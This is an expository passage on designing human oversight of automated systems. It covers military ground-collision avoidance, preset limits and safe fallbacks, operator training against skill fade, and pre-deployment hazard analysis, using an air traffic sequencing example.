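An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive loses about 210 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. It is descending at 125 metres a second, so the software could start the pull-up as late as 1.7 seconds before impact, ignoring safety margins and the time needed to roll. A warning to a pilot who takes two seconds to respond would have to sound 250 metres higher. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so many of these earlier warnings would be unnecessary.

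LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) note in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a contractor's report for the FAA, that pilots often ignore or disable systems that produce too many needless warnings. Designers of Auto GCAS follow three rules: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system avoiding needless activations, on recovery manoeuvres that resembled their own, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

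Official counts of the people saved differ slightly. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's count may be old, since its text still refers to June 2019 as a future date. But the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, 2026).

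It can be hard to decide what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's version of the system with three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 save definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The clearest cases are those in which the pilot had lost consciousness, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up without the software. Popular Science describes two such cases in Nevada, where the software activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The software took no effective control away from them, because they had none while unconscious, and it gave them the chance to regain it.

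The software can also be wrong, and an unnecessary manoeuvre near the ground could cause a crash. In the 737 MAX accidents, software moved the aircraft's nose because of bad data. LeClair and colleagues therefore say that a civilian version must let the pilot immediately disconnect the software and fly by hand.

A civilian version also has to be gentler, because certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. Recovering from the fighter's dive at 2 g would take about 850 metres of height, so the software would have to act four times as high, when a pilot might still be planning to pull up. Light aircraft fly much more slowly and need less height, but mountains remain difficult for them. LeClair and colleagues found that gentle manoeuvres may be enough if the software can choose among several escape paths. Their experimental system caused few needless activations in 61.3 hours of flight, but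 that is far too little flying to show how often a rare, dangerous activation would occur. The tests also exposed critical faults in the software.

### Limits set in advance and safe fallback

Auto GCAS enforces a single limit, the ground. Designers can give other machines limits too, such as an area they may not leave or a time at which they must stop. Like a cap on a trading program's orders, these limits take effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. A minimum delay before a weapon fires, by contrast, helps only if the operator uses the extra seconds well. Boardman and McNeish add preprogrammed responses and conditions under which a machine must abort. For example, a drone might return home if it loses its link.

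A limit has to allow for the machine's reaction time, braking distance and position error. Suppose a drone inspecting a dam must not cross a nearby road. It flies at 10 metres a second and takes half a second to react, so it travels 5 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs 20 metres to stop, and its position estimate may be wrong by 5 metres. The software must therefore trigger the stop at least 30 metres before the road, and further away if wind could push the drone towards it.

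Safe fallback applies the same idea when an operator doesn't respond. Many trains stop if the driver releases a pedal or fails to press a button at regular intervals, and an automated car stops if its driver ignores a takeover request. A level 6 machine, by contrast, acts unless someone vetoes it.

Stopping isn't safe for every machine. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's orders to a new database could leave some orders in both places and others in neither. Engineers avoid this by grouping the changes so the software either completes them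 all or undoes them all.

The right fallback can also depend on facts the machine gets wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to clear the road. In this case the taxi should have stayed where it was, because the pedestrian was underneath, and it dragged her about 6 metres.

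Fallback rules can fail when their designers or the machine's sensors miss something important. Puscas points out that an interface gives operators a chance to step in when events no longer match the plan. Operators still have to recognise the problem and do the work by hand.

### Practising for failure

Operators can learn to expect failures by experiencing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The study was too small to establish whether they also followed wrong advice less often.

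Practice can become too predictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they had to rehearse regularly. The pilots responded well when each emergency came as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. They had practised responding to the emergencies more than recognising them. Airlines can vary the timing and symptoms of emergencies in training, though this makes it harder to grade everyone on the same test.

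People also lose some skills faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Occasional landings by hand may therefore preserve the skill that needs the least practice, and pilots also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer.

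In a meta-analysis, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) also found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. Operators can easily go that long without handling a rare failure. If a system fails once in 5,000 hours and an operator works 1,600 hours a year, she will face a real failure about once every three years. With four simulator sessions a year, she would practice about 12 times in those three years.

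Adaptive automation could provide some of this practice during normal work, but nobody knows how well. None of the studies Johnson combined measured long-term skill retention. Only two tested people on manual work afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive support.

### Finding control gaps before deployment

A machine is cheapest to change while it exists only on paper, so engineers have developed ways to look for control problems at that stage. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson and Thomas describe in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). For every command a person or computer can give, analysts ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. In an analysis of interdependence,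 they instead look for places where people and machines need each other's help.

Designers can also check their plans against what others have required. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from 14 sources and sorted them into six categories, which cover matters such as status information, safe modes after a failure, and a human override. A second collection of 448 requirements contained 36 that did not fit these categories. Designers can use the list to notice that a design has no override, but not to judge whether an operator would have time to use one.

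Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look more closely at what passes between person and machine. Analysts diagram the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark every point where information or a command passes between them. They then ask how each exchange could fail. For example, the machine's output may be inaccurate or unstable, or the person may ignore it or use it for the wrong purpose. Finally, they trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

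Larwood and colleagues apply this to a fictional airport where software recommends the order in which aircraft should land. They based the scenario on an incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the scenario, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The software and the controller each work out where to put it in the queue, and the controller decides whether to use the software's answer.

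The table covers the moment when the recommendation appears on her screen. Larwood and colleagues describe the failures, and the last two columns build on their example.

| Possible failure | What the controller loses | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended order keeps changing | Time to check it | Change it only when the new order is clearly better |
| She can't understand it | Grounds for accepting or rejecting it | Show the reason, such as "12 minutes of fuel left" |
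| She needs too long to understand it | Time for the other aircraft | Highlight only the aircraft that have moved |
| The traffic is unlike anything the software was designed for | Reliable advice | Warn her when conditions approach the design limits |

Suppose the software updates its recommended order every eight seconds, and an operator needs 12 seconds to read it and check it against the radar. She is four seconds short, so each recommendation disappears before she has finished checking it. She may start to ignore the software, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues describe both outcomes, and suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance once the system is in use.

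Holding each recommendation steady for 30 seconds would leave her 18 seconds to spare, but the order would sometimes be out of date. The system would have to make an exception when an aircraft reported a fuel emergency, and the display would have to make that change obvious. She would then need to check the new order quickly at the busiest moment.

The three researchers work for Synoptix, an engineering company, and don't report a trial comparing their method with others. The diagram shows when the controller may run out of time, but the 12-second figure can't be read from it. To get that figure, the airport would have to time real controllers in a simulator with a full queue of aircraft, one of them short of fuel.
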